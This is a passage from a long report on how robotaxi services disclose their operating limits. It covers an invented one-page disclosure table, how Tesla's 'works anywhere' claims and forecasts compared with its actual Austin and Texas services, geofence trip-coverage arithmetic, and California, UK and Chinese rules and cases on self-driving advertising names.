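Sudden closures cause the most trouble on the way home. When Waymo paused its Bay Area service for the November storm, anyone who had taken one of its cars to work that morning had to find another way back. A company that tracks a storm and reduces its fleet beforehand, as Waymo did, knows enough to warn riders that morning that they may not get a ride home. Companies can give the same warning before a festival with a published date or a planned power shutoff.

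If a closure happens during a trip, riders need to know what the company will do with them. In its application to expand, Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that its support staff can arrange a replacement Waymo when a trip is interrupted, and that riders can change their drop-off point along the way or use the car's screen to signal that they need urgent help. A replacement Waymo helps after a flat tire, but when a storm has stopped the whole fleet, the rider needs a taxi or a bus, and the company could say in advance whether it will pay.

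Riders may also want to know what kind of car is coming, particularly if it has no steering wheel. The CPUC already requires companies to include a photo of the vehicle in the notice passengers consent to. Baker's draft would make a company update its notice and consent plan before adding a new model. Waymo, Zoox and Volkswagen opposed any extra notice for vehicles built without human controls. Tesla supported telling passengers in advance but opposed requiring their explicit agreement. Tesla's position seems sensible, since a passenger who objects can cancel the ride.

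A service area drawn on a map is sometimes too coarse to tell riders what they need to know. At San Francisco's airport, according to 驾驶美学, Waymo picks up passengers at the rental car center, which travelers have to reach on the airport's train. It is accurate to say that Waymo "serves the airport", but travelers with luggage or small children would want to know about the train before choosing a ride.

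### The Stay in Your Lane Act

Outside California, people outside a company often know only the limits it chooses to publish. If the ODD is not public, nobody else can check whether the company correctly stated in a federal crash report that the car was inside or outside it.

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced the Stay in Your Lane Act on December 17, 2025, to change this. According to the summary on congress.wiki, an unofficial bill tracker, the act would require a manufacturer to define the ODD of its driving automation system, submit the definition to NHTSA, publish the exact declaration on a public website and ensure that the system does not operate outside that domain.

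The bill would probably cover much more than robotaxis. If it follows SAE's broad use of "driving automation system", makers of ordinary cars with lane-keeping features would have to publish the limits of those features too. For recalls, the bill also appears to treat the requirement to stay within the domain like a federal safety standard. If so, a car that drove outside its declared domain could need a recall even if nobody showed that the driving was dangerous.

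The weakness of a publication rule is that the manufacturer writes the declaration. A cautious lawyer might advise declaring as broad a domain as possible, since the car would then almost never be outside it. Waymo's California statement would satisfy such a rule. A broad declaration would still hold the company to what it had claimed, but for a driver deciding whether to use lane-keeping on a foggy night, it would be worse than none if it made the driver overconfident.

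The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Markey introduced it, and congress.wiki lists no progress since then. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it in the next few weeks. A senator could reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### A one-page disclosure

One page can serve most of these readers if it lists the approved domain, the service area and tonight's restrictions separately. The example below, for the hypothetical theater-district service in California, uses only invented entries.

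| Field | Entry | Misunderstanding it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Open now | Open. Friday, December 4, 9:10 p.m. Rain 4.5 mm/h and rising. | That a map someone saw last week describes tonight |
| Where you can ride | The four square miles outlined in blue. The state has also approved the gray area east of the canal, which opens in the spring. | That cars will come wherever the state has approved them |
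| Roads | City streets with limits up to 35 mph. No freeways or rail crossings. No River Road after sunset in rain. | That the car will take the quickest route |
| Hours | 6 p.m. to 1 a.m. Every trip must end by 1 a.m. | That a 20-minute ride can start at 12:50 |
| Speed | Up to 35 mph, or 25 mph when rain exceeds 2.5 mm/h. | That a slow car in the rain is broken |
| Weather | We stop taking requests when rain reaches 5.2 mm/h. The cars' design limit is 7.6. No snow, ice or standing water. | That "runs in rain" means any rain, or that the car becomes unsafe at 5.2 |
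| Person on board | None. Remote staff can advise the car but cannot steer or brake. | That somebody can take the wheel, in the car or from a distance |
| If we close during your trip | The car finishes trips of up to 15 minutes. Otherwise it parks, and we pay for a taxi. | That getting in guarantees arriving |
| Cars | 12. The usual wait is 8 minutes, and longer after the theaters empty. | That a large map means a short wait |
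| Approvals | The DMV approved the driving domain, and the CPUC approved the passenger safety plan. Neither agency tests each street. | That a permit is a guarantee |
| Changes this year | March 2: added Mill Street. October 9: removed two blocks after a car stopped in flood water. | That limits only ever widen |
| Long stops last month | Three stops of more than 15 minutes, with times and intersections. | That a car within its limits never blocks anyone |
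| Contacts | One number for riders. A separate line for police and fire, answered within 30 seconds. | That a fire captain should call customer service |

Some rows matter mainly to one group. A rider may read only the first eight, while a transit agency would turn first to the information on long stops. A regulator could compare the road, speed and weather rows with the permit and with the logs of any car that had a crash.

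The weather row gives two numbers to protect the company as well as the rider. If the page gave only the design limit, people would complain whenever the service closed early. With only the closing point, a lawyer could present 5.3 millimeters of rain as a breach, although the cars were designed for up to 7.6. Giving both shows that the service closes early to leave a margin.

A company can keep the page current. Most of the rows change a few times a year, and only the first changes during an evening. The company's fleet system already holds the current restrictions because it uses them to refuse trips. If the software that closes the service also writes the top row, that row will lag behind the closure by a few seconds at most.

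Suppose a theatergoer checks the page during the intermission, at 9:10. The rain reading is 4.5 and rising, and the service stops taking requests at 5.2. She can't know whether it will still be open when the play ends, but she has time to book a taxi in case it isn't. At 9:35 the gauge reads 5.4, and the top row changes to "closed to new trips".

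## Checking claims that a robotaxi can drive anywhere

A disclosure page like the theater-district service's would let anyone quickly check a claim that a robotaxi can drive anywhere. Without one, people have to piece together a service's limits from apps, permits and news reports. The best-known such claim is Elon Musk's. Before Tesla's robotaxis started in Austin in June 2025, Musk called the technology "a general solution that works anywhere", in contrast to Waymo's city-by-city approach, according to *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (Kirkham and Sriram, 2026).

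### Three meanings of "anywhere"

The claim that a robotaxi can drive anywhere could mean that the same software can drive in a new city without engineers adapting it to the local streets. It could also mean that customers can get a ride almost anywhere, or it could be a forecast that they will soon be able to.

People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. A video of a Tesla driving well in an unfamiliar town is some evidence about the software, but the town may have no robotaxi service. A geofence proves that the service is limited, but it doesn't refute the software claim, because a company can hold capable software back. In the letters used earlier, the software claim is about D, what the system can be designed for; the service claim is about S and N, where and when people can ride; and the forecast is about S at some later date.

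Software that works equally well everywhere is also not necessarily safe. Suppose that in every city, a system makes a mistake that would cause a crash once every 5,000 miles. An attentive driver who catches the mistakes might find it useful, but without that driver, a fleet covering 200,000 miles a day would crash 40 times a day. Anyone claiming that software works everywhere should therefore also state whether it needs a person watching.

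### Six questions

The answers to the first round of questions should come from the company's own app, terms of service and announcements.

1. Where can a customer start and end a trip? Placing pins in the app is a better check than looking at the outline.
2. When does the service run, and does a trip have to end by closing time?
3. What weather stops it?
4. Which roads may the cars use? A quote for a trip that would normally take a freeway gives a quick answer.
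5. Who is on board or watching? It could be a driver, an employee with a stop button, someone in a car behind, a remote assistant or nobody.
6. What happens at the limit? The car might refuse the trip, reroute, pull over, stop in its lane or rely on a person to step in.

Each answer needs a date. Tesla changed its closing time in Austin four times in 17 months, so a true statement about its hours could become false a few weeks later.

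The next step is to compare the answers with what others have recorded. Permits are most useful in California, where they state the approved area and whether a company may run without a driver. A Texas authorization has no map, so it can confirm only that the company may operate. To check a map, readers can use Robotaxi Tracker, an independent site that measures service areas and counts cars. Incident reports can contradict a company's claims, as a freeway crash would if the company said its cars kept off freeways. They can also reveal a weakness that the company's public description leaves out, as Waymo's recall filings did for construction zones.

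If sources disagree about where or when the service runs, the narrowest one is usually right, because a customer can't get a ride if the app refuses the pickup, even where the map shows coverage. The limits that reveal the most about what the software can do are those that cost the company money and that no regulator imposed.

### Tesla's launch in Austin

Tesla's first geofence covered part of south-central Austin, from Zilker and South Lamar to Lakeshore and East Riverside-Oltorf, according to ArenaEV's *Tesla Robotaxi service begins cautiously with $4.20 rides in Austin*. The cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight. AutoGuide's *Tesla Robotaxis Are Officially On The Loose In Texas* reported that they drove only in clear weather and avoided highways and "complex" major intersections. Outlook Business' *Tesla Launches Invite-Only Robotaxi Service in Austin with 2025 Model Y Fleet* reported a fleet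 of 10 to 20 cars.

Tesla chose the riders, whom Smart Cities Dive described as apparently mostly social media influencers and Tesla supporters. Fortune (2025) reported that most had traveled to Austin for the launch. Their reviews were glowing, but people who travel to attend a launch are less demanding than typical taxi customers.

A Tesla employee, whom the company called a safety monitor, sat in the front passenger seat on every ride. AutoGuide reported that the monitor held a button that would stop the car immediately, and that Tesla had not explained what other control the monitor had. Some cars reportedly also had chase vehicles and remote operators. So at least part of the answer to the sixth question was that a person stopped the car. If Tesla was relying on the monitors to prevent crashes, the service needed driver supervision and was not driverless, even though nobody sat behind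 the wheel. A count of how often the monitors pressed the button would help show whether Tesla was relying on them.

Permits were no help at the time because Texas's new authorization law, signed on June 20, two days before the launch, did not take effect until September 1. Smart Cities Dive reported that some state lawmakers had asked Tesla to wait until then.

Tesla's service was therefore far from general in June 2025. In May, Musk had told CNBC that Tesla would geofence the cars to the parts of Austin it considered safest and route them around intersections it wasn't confident about. These limits are consistent with "works anywhere" only if the phrase describes the software and not the conditions for running it without a driver.

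### The forecasts

On July 23, 2025, a month after Tesla's robotaxi launch, Musk told investors that the company would probably have autonomous ride-hailing for "half the population of the U.S. by the end of the year". He called this a goal, subject to regulatory approval, according to Michigan Public's *Tesla profits slide 16%, despite Elon Musk's pivot back to his companies* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had about a dozen cars in Austin at the time, and that they had driven 7,000 miles in 31 days. That is about 226 miles a day for the whole fleet, roughly what one or two busy taxis drive.

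To reach half the population, about 170 million people, Tesla would have had to fully cover roughly the 40 largest metropolitan areas in just over five months.

Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reports that by October Tesla was forecasting service in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas by the end of the year, including some in Nevada, Florida and Arizona, with no monitors in large parts of Austin. The ten largest US metropolitan areas hold only about a quarter of the population, so Tesla had cut its July forecast by at least half while keeping the same deadline.

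The table sets each forecast beside the service that Tesla was running when it made the forecast.

| Forecast made | Forecast | Running at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Half the US population by the end of 2025 | About a dozen cars in part of Austin, with monitors | Austin with monitors and the Bay Area with drivers |
| October 2025 | 8 to 10 metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 | Austin with monitors and the Bay Area with drivers | The same two |
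| January 2026 | Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas by the end of June | Austin, where rides without monitors were starting | At most three: Dallas, Houston and Miami |
| October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in 2027 | Driverless service in six Texas and Florida cities | Not yet due |

Tesla has missed all three deadlines that have passed, though by less each time. Tampa and Orlando opened three weeks after the January plan's deadline. In October, *Tesla eyes San Antonio for Cybercab launch as robotaxi race heats up* (CultureMap San Antonio, 2026) still listed Phoenix and Las Vegas as coming markets, along with San Antonio and Jacksonville. San Antonio opened within two weeks, according to *Tesla Robotaxi begins San Antonio service* (Karlis, 2026).

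On November 19, Tesla was running driverless robotaxis in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to Kothari in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. The metropolitan areas of these cities have about 34 million people. Even if Tesla covered every street in those areas, it would reach a tenth of the US population, almost a year after the date by which Musk had hoped to reach half.

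The meaning of "unsupervised" has changed, which makes progress hard to follow. Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) lists a quarter of a million "unsupervised" miles in Austin by October 2025, when the driver's seat was empty but a monitor still rode in the car. By July 2026 Tesla was reporting 2.5 million paid miles, including 380,000 with no employee aboard. Because the two figures use different definitions, the 130,000-mile difference between them does not measure how many driverless miles Tesla added in those nine months.

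Tesla's record is more a reason to doubt its dates than its direction. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reported the 2027 forecast, which depends partly on which customers it includes. The skipped question was about upgrades for owners whose cars have an older computer. Federal regulators could also slow the robotaxi business. In the fall of 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, meets federal safety standards (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*).

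### The expansion of 2026

In June 2026 Tesla announced that its geofence now covered the whole Austin metropolitan area. It had 20 cars there, according to TechNews' *Tesla Robotaxi 服務範圍再擴大，問題是車輛沒增加* (2026). Robotaxi Tracker, however, measured a smaller service area of about 272 square miles earlier in the year, 443 in November and 689 in early December, as reported in IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). The official metropolitan area spans five counties and about 4,200 square miles, so the December map covers roughly 16% of it. Much of the rest is farmland, and the share of residents inside the map must be far higher than 16%.

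The fleet has grown faster than the service area. By the formula for waiting times given earlier, if 20 idle cars were spread over 272 square miles, the nearest would be an average of 1.8 miles from a customer. Tesla had more than 300 Cybercabs working in Austin by October, and with 300 idle cars over 689 square miles, the average would be 0.8 miles. So the December service is more usable than the June one, despite covering an area two and a half times as large.

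At the July 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked why Tesla still had dozens of cars instead of hundreds. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, replied that growth in miles was "literally exponential" and still at an early stage. His claim has held up since. The cars had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor by the time of the call and nearly 2 million by the end of September, and Tesla announced 10 million on December 2.

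Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla had not said whether the 10 million included supervised miles. By rough arithmetic, it probably didn't include many. The fleet was driving about 230,000 miles a day by early December, nearly three times as much as six weeks before. Steady growth at that pace gives about 7 million miles for October and November, or about 9 million with the earlier 2 million. Adding the 2.1 million paid miles Tesla had driven with staff aboard by July would take the total well past 10 million.

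A robotaxi map's square mileage doesn't show how much of the area the company serves. Tesla's Houston service opened in April with about 25 square miles in the northwest of the county, miles from downtown. The October extension included downtown spots that Tesla would not serve. Lambert reported that Ethan McKanna, who runs Robotaxi Tracker, placed a pickup pin well inside the published outline and the app refused it. McKanna said published robotaxi maps are often "kind of fake", since operators don't serve every street inside them, and called Houston probably the worst case he had seen. The pin test is therefore worth doing on every company's map.

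### What can be said for Tesla

Tesla has good reason to think that its software transfers quickly to new cities. It trains the software on driving from its customers' cars, which use a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla North reports that customers had driven more than six billion miles with the system by October 2025. A year later, according to 苏, it had 1.74 million active subscriptions and was available in nine European Union countries. Few other companies have data from so many kinds of road. If the software learned from all of them, a new city should differ less from its training data.

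The pace of launches in 2026 is consistent with this. Between April and November, Tesla opened service in seven cities besides Austin. Waymo took about a year to prepare its Denver service, although the two companies may have had different standards for when to open.

Tesla could also have started in a small area out of caution. Shortly before the launch, Musk wrote that Tesla was being "super paranoid about safety" (Fortune, 2025). Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors in July 2026 that the company wanted to sort out problems with a small fleet before deploying at scale. Starting small makes sense even if the software can drive anywhere, because a dozen cars with monitors will do less damage than a thousand without them while the company looks for rare but serious mistakes.

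But the same small area would be just as sensible for a company whose software needed a lot of local work. If the software is general and Tesla is being careful, the cars should spread into busy districts as readily as quiet ones once the company gains confidence. In July 2026 Kirkham and Sriram found that service in Miami, Houston, Tampa and Orlando was limited to neighborhoods with less traffic outside the city centers. Most taxi customers are in the centers, so Tesla was giving up fares, presumably because it expected the cars to do worse there.

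On the same call, Tesla vice president Lars Moravy also cited differences in regulation between cities. That can't explain much in Texas, where one state authorization covers Austin, Dallas and Houston. Taneja's explanation, that there were "different kinks" in the software and the operations, is more convincing, and it is harder to reconcile with the claim that the software works anywhere.

Highways are the clearest example of a limit on "anywhere" that Tesla set itself. Its customers use the supervised system on highways every day, yet the Cybercab was still avoiding them in Austin in September, which led to trips like the one that took 70 minutes instead of 10. No Texas regulator required this. The software can evidently drive on a highway with a person watching, but Tesla did not yet trust the Cybercab to do so without one, and keeping it off highways was a reasonable decision.

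### The supervised service in California

Tesla's Bay Area rides have a driver on board. The company told the California Public Utilities Commission in February 2026 that customers there learn when they sign up that their ride will use a Level 2 system.

By October 2025 this service had covered more than a million miles, four times as many as Tesla's cars in Austin. Those miles show that the system is useful to a professional driver in heavy traffic, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform without one, because nobody outside the company can see which mistakes the drivers prevented.

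Tesla's robotaxis have drivers in California partly because of the state's rules, as Kothari says, but also because Tesla has not gone through the state's permit process for autonomous vehicles. Waymo and Zoox have gone through it, and they operate without drivers under the same rules.

News reports disagree about how many cities Tesla serves. Some called Fort Worth the eighth when service opened there on November 3, and others called San Antonio the eighth six days later. The first count probably includes the Bay Area and the second leaves it out. Someone checking a claim about driverless service should leave it out too.

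### Waymo's "highly transferable" system

In its California statement, Waymo calls only its software "highly transferable" and promises to validate each new area first, so its claim is much easier to defend than "works anywhere".

The claim is also vague, because it doesn't put a number on "highly." The available evidence is mostly favorable. Waymo was in 14 cities by September 2026 and was expanding five of its markets within a single week in October, as Lambert reported. But adding neighborhoods in a city where the cars already drive is an easier test than entering a new city. Outsiders also can't tell whether Waymo spent its year in Denver correcting the software, or checking that it needed no correction, finding depots and training staff.

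Waymo could make the claim testable by publishing how often its cars make a given kind of mistake in their first months in a new city and in cities where they have driven for years. If the two rates were close, the system would transfer in the way that matters to the new city's residents. Winter in Denver will be an interesting case, because the California statement excludes driverless operation in widespread snow or ice.

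Faults also transfer between cities. Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones in Phoenix and then in the Bay Area a month later, because the software had the same weakness in both places. A company that uses the same driving software in every city has each fault in all of them until it corrects the software, and the correction then benefits all of them.

### A Chinese company's count of cities

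WeRide, a Guangzhou company, called its driving platform "highly adaptable" in its 2025 press releases. As evidence, it said its vehicles had been "tested or operated" in more than 30 cities across 11 countries.

This claim fails the fifth question. A city where one vehicle ran a short trial with an engineer aboard counts the same as a city with a daily taxi service. WeRide also makes minibuses and street sweepers, so a place on the list may have no WeRide taxis. The number is evidence that engineers can get the system running in many places with a person watching, but a traveler can't use it to find a driverless ride.

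Better evidence came in November 2025, when WeRide began carrying Uber passengers in Abu Dhabi with no staff in the car, starting on Yas Island, a leisure district with theme parks and a racetrack. WeRide had developed its system largely on Chinese streets, and Abu Dhabi has different signs, drivers and weather. The service supports the claim about software, but only for one carefully chosen district. In China, it is easier than in Texas to check whether a company can run its cars without staff, because a city's permit normally shows whether the company still needs a person on board.

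### How much of a city a geofence serves

A service area is usually smaller than it looks, because a trip has two ends. Suppose that half of all the places where trips in a city start or finish lie inside the geofence. If the two ends of a trip were independent, like two coin tosses, the chance that both were inside would be

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25,

so the service could offer about a quarter of all trips. If its hours cover 85% of demand, the share falls to 0.25 × 0.85, or about 21%. A company that announces coverage of "half the city" could therefore be turning away four trips in five.

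Small exaggerations on the map also matter because both ends of a trip must be usable, so the share of usable trip ends is squared. If the app refuses pickups at a tenth of the places inside the outline, that share drops from 50% to 45%, and the share of trips drops from 21% to 17%. To serve half of all trips at any hour, a company would need about 71% of trip ends, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5.

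Real trips are not coin tosses. People mostly travel near home, and about half of American trips are shorter than three miles, so a trip that starts inside the area is likely to end there too. If *p* is the share of trip ends inside and *ρ* is the correlation between the two ends, the share of trips with both ends inside is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The correlation is 0 when one end gives no information about the other, and 1 when both ends are always on the same side of the boundary. The table uses *p* = 0.5.

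| Correlation between the two ends | Both ends inside | After allowing for hours (85%) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 12.5% | 11% |
| 0 | 25% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 43% |

A compact area around a city center, with homes, offices and restaurants close together, probably belongs in the lower half of the table. The top row can apply if a company covers only quiet suburbs and most of their residents' taxi trips go downtown or to the airport, because nearly every trip then crosses the boundary. Tesla's first Houston zone had some of this problem because it was miles from downtown. A resident could ride to a local shop but not to a concert downtown.

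The share of trips that fall within service hours also varies by area. The 85% is a citywide average, and late-night demand concentrates around bars and theaters. If the geofence contains most of them, perhaps only 75% of the trips inside it fall within service hours, which would lower the 21% to 19%. A ban on freeways doesn't change the figure, because the trips remain possible, but fewer people would want them.

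The estimate is sensitive to its first input, as San Antonio shows. *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio* (Schock, 2026), an AI-assisted article relaying Electrek, reports that Robotaxi Tracker measured Tesla's opening area there at 274 square miles, against 59 for Waymo. It says that Tesla's area holds about a million people, or 51% of the metropolitan region, but that region has about 2.8 million people, so a million is nearer 36%. If trip ends were spread like residents and independent of each other, the service could offer 26% of trips using the 51% figure and 13% using the 36% figure, before allowing for operating hours or places that the app refuses. The area's share of trip ends is probably higher than its share of residents, since it reaches from the northern loop road to just south of downtown.

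The companies can measure this directly. Their apps record every request, including those they turn down because of the place or the hour, so Tesla or Waymo could publish the share of requested trips that it serves in each city. Even that figure would somewhat overstate how much of the demand they meet, because people who know that the cars won't come stop asking.

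## Rules on names and advertising for self-driving cars

Lawmakers have concentrated on drivers who wrongly believe that their car drives itself, so most advertising rules for automated cars restrict driver assistance sold as self-driving. That mistake can cause a crash, whereas a rider who hears that a robotaxi can drive anywhere can usually learn its limits from the app before paying. A company that overstates where or when its driverless service runs is mainly subject to general consumer and investor law.

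### California's two rules

The California DMV kept its regulation on advertising when it rewrote its deployment rules in April 2026. A manufacturer may not advertise a vehicle for sale or lease as autonomous unless the vehicle meets the state's definition of autonomous (SAE Level 3, 4 or 5) and the manufacturer held a deployment permit when it built the vehicle. The rule also covers any other term that the manufacturer knows, or with reasonable care should know, will probably lead a reasonably prudent person to think the vehicle is autonomous.

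The permit condition could be awkward for Tesla, which forecasts unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in 2027. Even if a software update made an older Tesla drive itself, Tesla apparently could not advertise that car as autonomous when reselling it in California, because the company had no deployment permit when it built the car.

In 2022, the legislature added a statute that covers only Level 2 driver-assistance features. *Vehicle Code section 24011.5* (Public.Law) requires that the buyer get a notice naming the feature and describing its functions and limitations. It also bars manufacturers and dealers from naming or marketing the feature in language that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the car is autonomous or that the feature has functionality it lacks.

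That last clause covers claims about an ODD as well as claims about autonomy. If a carmaker advertised lane-keeping for "any road" but the feature worked only on mapped highways, the advertisement would probably violate the statute, even if it also told drivers to keep watching the road.

Legislators can confuse the terms too. A 2026 bill defined Level 2 and Level 3 systems as "advanced autonomous driving systems". The California Assembly Committee on Transportation objected in its analysis, *SB 1315* (2026), that this would in effect call virtually every new car autonomous, and proposed "advanced driver assistance system" instead.

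### The DMV's case against Tesla

The California DMV began investigating Tesla's marketing in 2021. In July 2022 it filed two complaints with the state's Office of Administrative Hearings, according to The Drive's *Tesla Falsely Advertises Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Tech*. It restated its accusations in November 2023. The accusations put at risk Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California.

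The department objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a sentence on Tesla's website about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla's system was Level 2, so the driver had to supervise the whole trip.

In 2023, Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names for years without acting, and that the First Amendment protected them (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). An administrative judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2024, but did not rule on whether the claims were true (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024).

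At the five-day hearing in July 2025, Tesla also argued that it had a Seventh Amendment right to a jury, according to the Daily Journal's *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising* (2025). The argument was weak because the Supreme Court has never applied that amendment to the states.

Judge Juliet Cox issued her proposed decision on November 20, 2025. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* gives the fullest account of her reasoning and quotes the ruling, though its tone is hostile to Tesla. Cox found the name "Autopilot" ambiguous rather than plainly false, but found that Tesla had used the ambiguity to mislead, because a reasonable person could think that a car on Autopilot doesn't need constant attention. She called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

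Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally, and that the sentence about trips without driver action described a future aim. Cox pointed out that Tesla had written that sentence in the present tense. She declined to order refunds because no measurable loss had been established. She recommended suspending both licenses for 30 days, and saw no reason to expect Tesla to change its marketing without that threat.

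The DMV adopted Cox's findings on December 16 but reduced the penalty. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing license, so the Fremont factory could keep operating, and gave the company 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before a 30-day sales suspension would take effect. Tesla objected that no customer had come forward with a complaint, but Cox had already written in her decision that the DMV may act to prevent deceptive advertising without proving that anyone was deceived.

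Tesla then dropped the Autopilot name and discontinued the feature in the United States and Canada, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026). On February 17, 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had done enough to avoid a suspension, and Tesla's sales were never interrupted.

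Tesla's American website still uses the name "Full Self-Driving", which Cox found false, but no longer uses "Autopilot", which she found only ambiguous. "Full Self-Driving" remains because Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" and the DMV accepted that as a fix, even though the added word contradicts the name.

Dutch regulators approved a more restrictive version of Tesla's driving system in April 2026 and stated that a car using it "is not self-driving". By October Tesla was calling it "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European sites (Claims Journal, *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators*, 2026), so it can evidently sell the product under a plain name.

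The California case isn't finished, because Tesla sued the DMV on February 13, four days before the department cleared it, to overturn the finding that it was a false advertiser. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) quotes Tesla's claim that nobody could buy either product without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the car was not autonomous. Tesla also argued that the DMV had relied almost entirely on one law professor. Electrek's account mentions surveys of people who had seen the marketing, so Tesla's description of the evidence looks incomplete.

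### Suits by buyers and investors

A regulator can stop a misleading name without showing who saw it, but customers seeking refunds usually have to show that they did. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin let thousands of California buyers sue Tesla together over its website's claim that every car sold since October 2016 had the hardware for full self-driving. She reasoned that Tesla is the main source of information about its own cars, and that almost everyone spending thousands of dollars on a package would read its description (excerpted in Tushnet 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*).

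A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out her order on October 16, 2026, holding that the buyers could not show that all of them had seen the statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The panel did not decide whether the statement was false, and the buyers have asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

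Robotaxi riders would have an easier time on this point because they all book through one app and could show that they saw the same screens, but each would have lost only a fare.

Marketing can expose a company to large damages after a crash. In August 2025, a Miami jury awarded more than $240 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot, after the victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold the system. Under California's naming statute, a company that gives the required notice can still be liable for negligence or a defective product.

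Federal agencies have looked at Tesla's claims but haven't produced a rule on names. *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules* (O'Kane, 2025) mentions investigations by the Justice Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. NHTSA warned in April 2024 that the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the system too much. But NHTSA regulates vehicle defects and can't order a company to rename a product that isn't defective.

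Investors can sue over statements that no car buyer relied on, including claims about a driverless service. In September 2024, a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a shareholder suit over Musk's self-driving claims. In August 2025, six weeks after the robotaxi launch in Austin, shareholders filed another in Texas, accusing Tesla and Musk of concealing how dangerous the cars were. American securities law protects forecasts if the company attaches meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false, so Musk's hedged forecast of service for half the US population would be hard to challenge.

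### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created two marketing offenses. One is using a protected term to promote or supply a vehicle that the government has not authorized or listed as self-driving. The other, according to the UK government's *Automated vehicles*, is issuing a commercial communication likely to confuse users into thinking that such a vehicle can drive itself without a person monitoring it.

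Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) explains that the offense on protected terms had no effect until ministers named the terms. They have now listed eight: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". The list takes effect on January 7, 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

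Based on its list of protected terms alone, Britain would treat Tesla's two names the opposite way from California. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" contains a protected term, so Tesla apparently could not use it for a car that still needs a driver. "Autopilot" is not on the list, so a prosecutor would have to show that it was likely to confuse people. The government is leaving "robotaxi" and "AI driver" to the same test, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles*.

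It is less clear who will bring the cases. During the consultation, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which polices British advertising with public enforcement bodies, asked the government to explain how enforcement would work.

China acted faster and less formally. In March 2025 three people died when a Xiaomi car crashed shortly after its driver-assistance system had been steering. The next month the industry ministry summoned about 60 companies and told them to stop exaggerating. According to minutes reported in the press, advertisements for driver assistance could not use terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving", and should instead give the system's level and call it "combined driver assistance". The instructions do not cover robotaxis, which are left to the cities that license them.

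### What names do to people's beliefs

These rules are based on the assumption that a system's name affects what people think it can do. The best-known evidence is a 2019 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. It covered about 2,000 drivers and five Level 2 systems, identified by name but not by maker. For Autopilot, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, while at most 33% thought so for any other name. About 6% thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. But Autopilot was already famous, so news about Tesla may have influenced the answers as much as the name did.

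In 2020 the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety tested two made-up names for the same Level 2 system. Ninety people drove a car with the system, which half of them knew as "AutonoDrive" and the other half as "DriveAssist". In the AutonoDrive group, 42% said the name made it sound as though the car could drive itself, compared with 11% in the DriveAssist group. The 95% confidence interval for that 31-point gap is about 14 to 48 points, so the name clearly had an effect, but its size is uncertain.

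The AutonoDrive group also expected more of the car. However, its training had stressed the system's benefits, while the DriveAssist group had heard more about the system's limits. The experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the training.

A 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety suggests that owners get confused about driver-assistance systems. Of the roughly 600 regular users of three systems it covered, 42% of those using Autopilot said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Brad Ideas' *California Law Tries To Force Tesla To Rename 'FSD' Product* argues that the public and legislators get confused about these systems but that Tesla's customers may not, and that Tesla might satisfy the statute by changing a few words.

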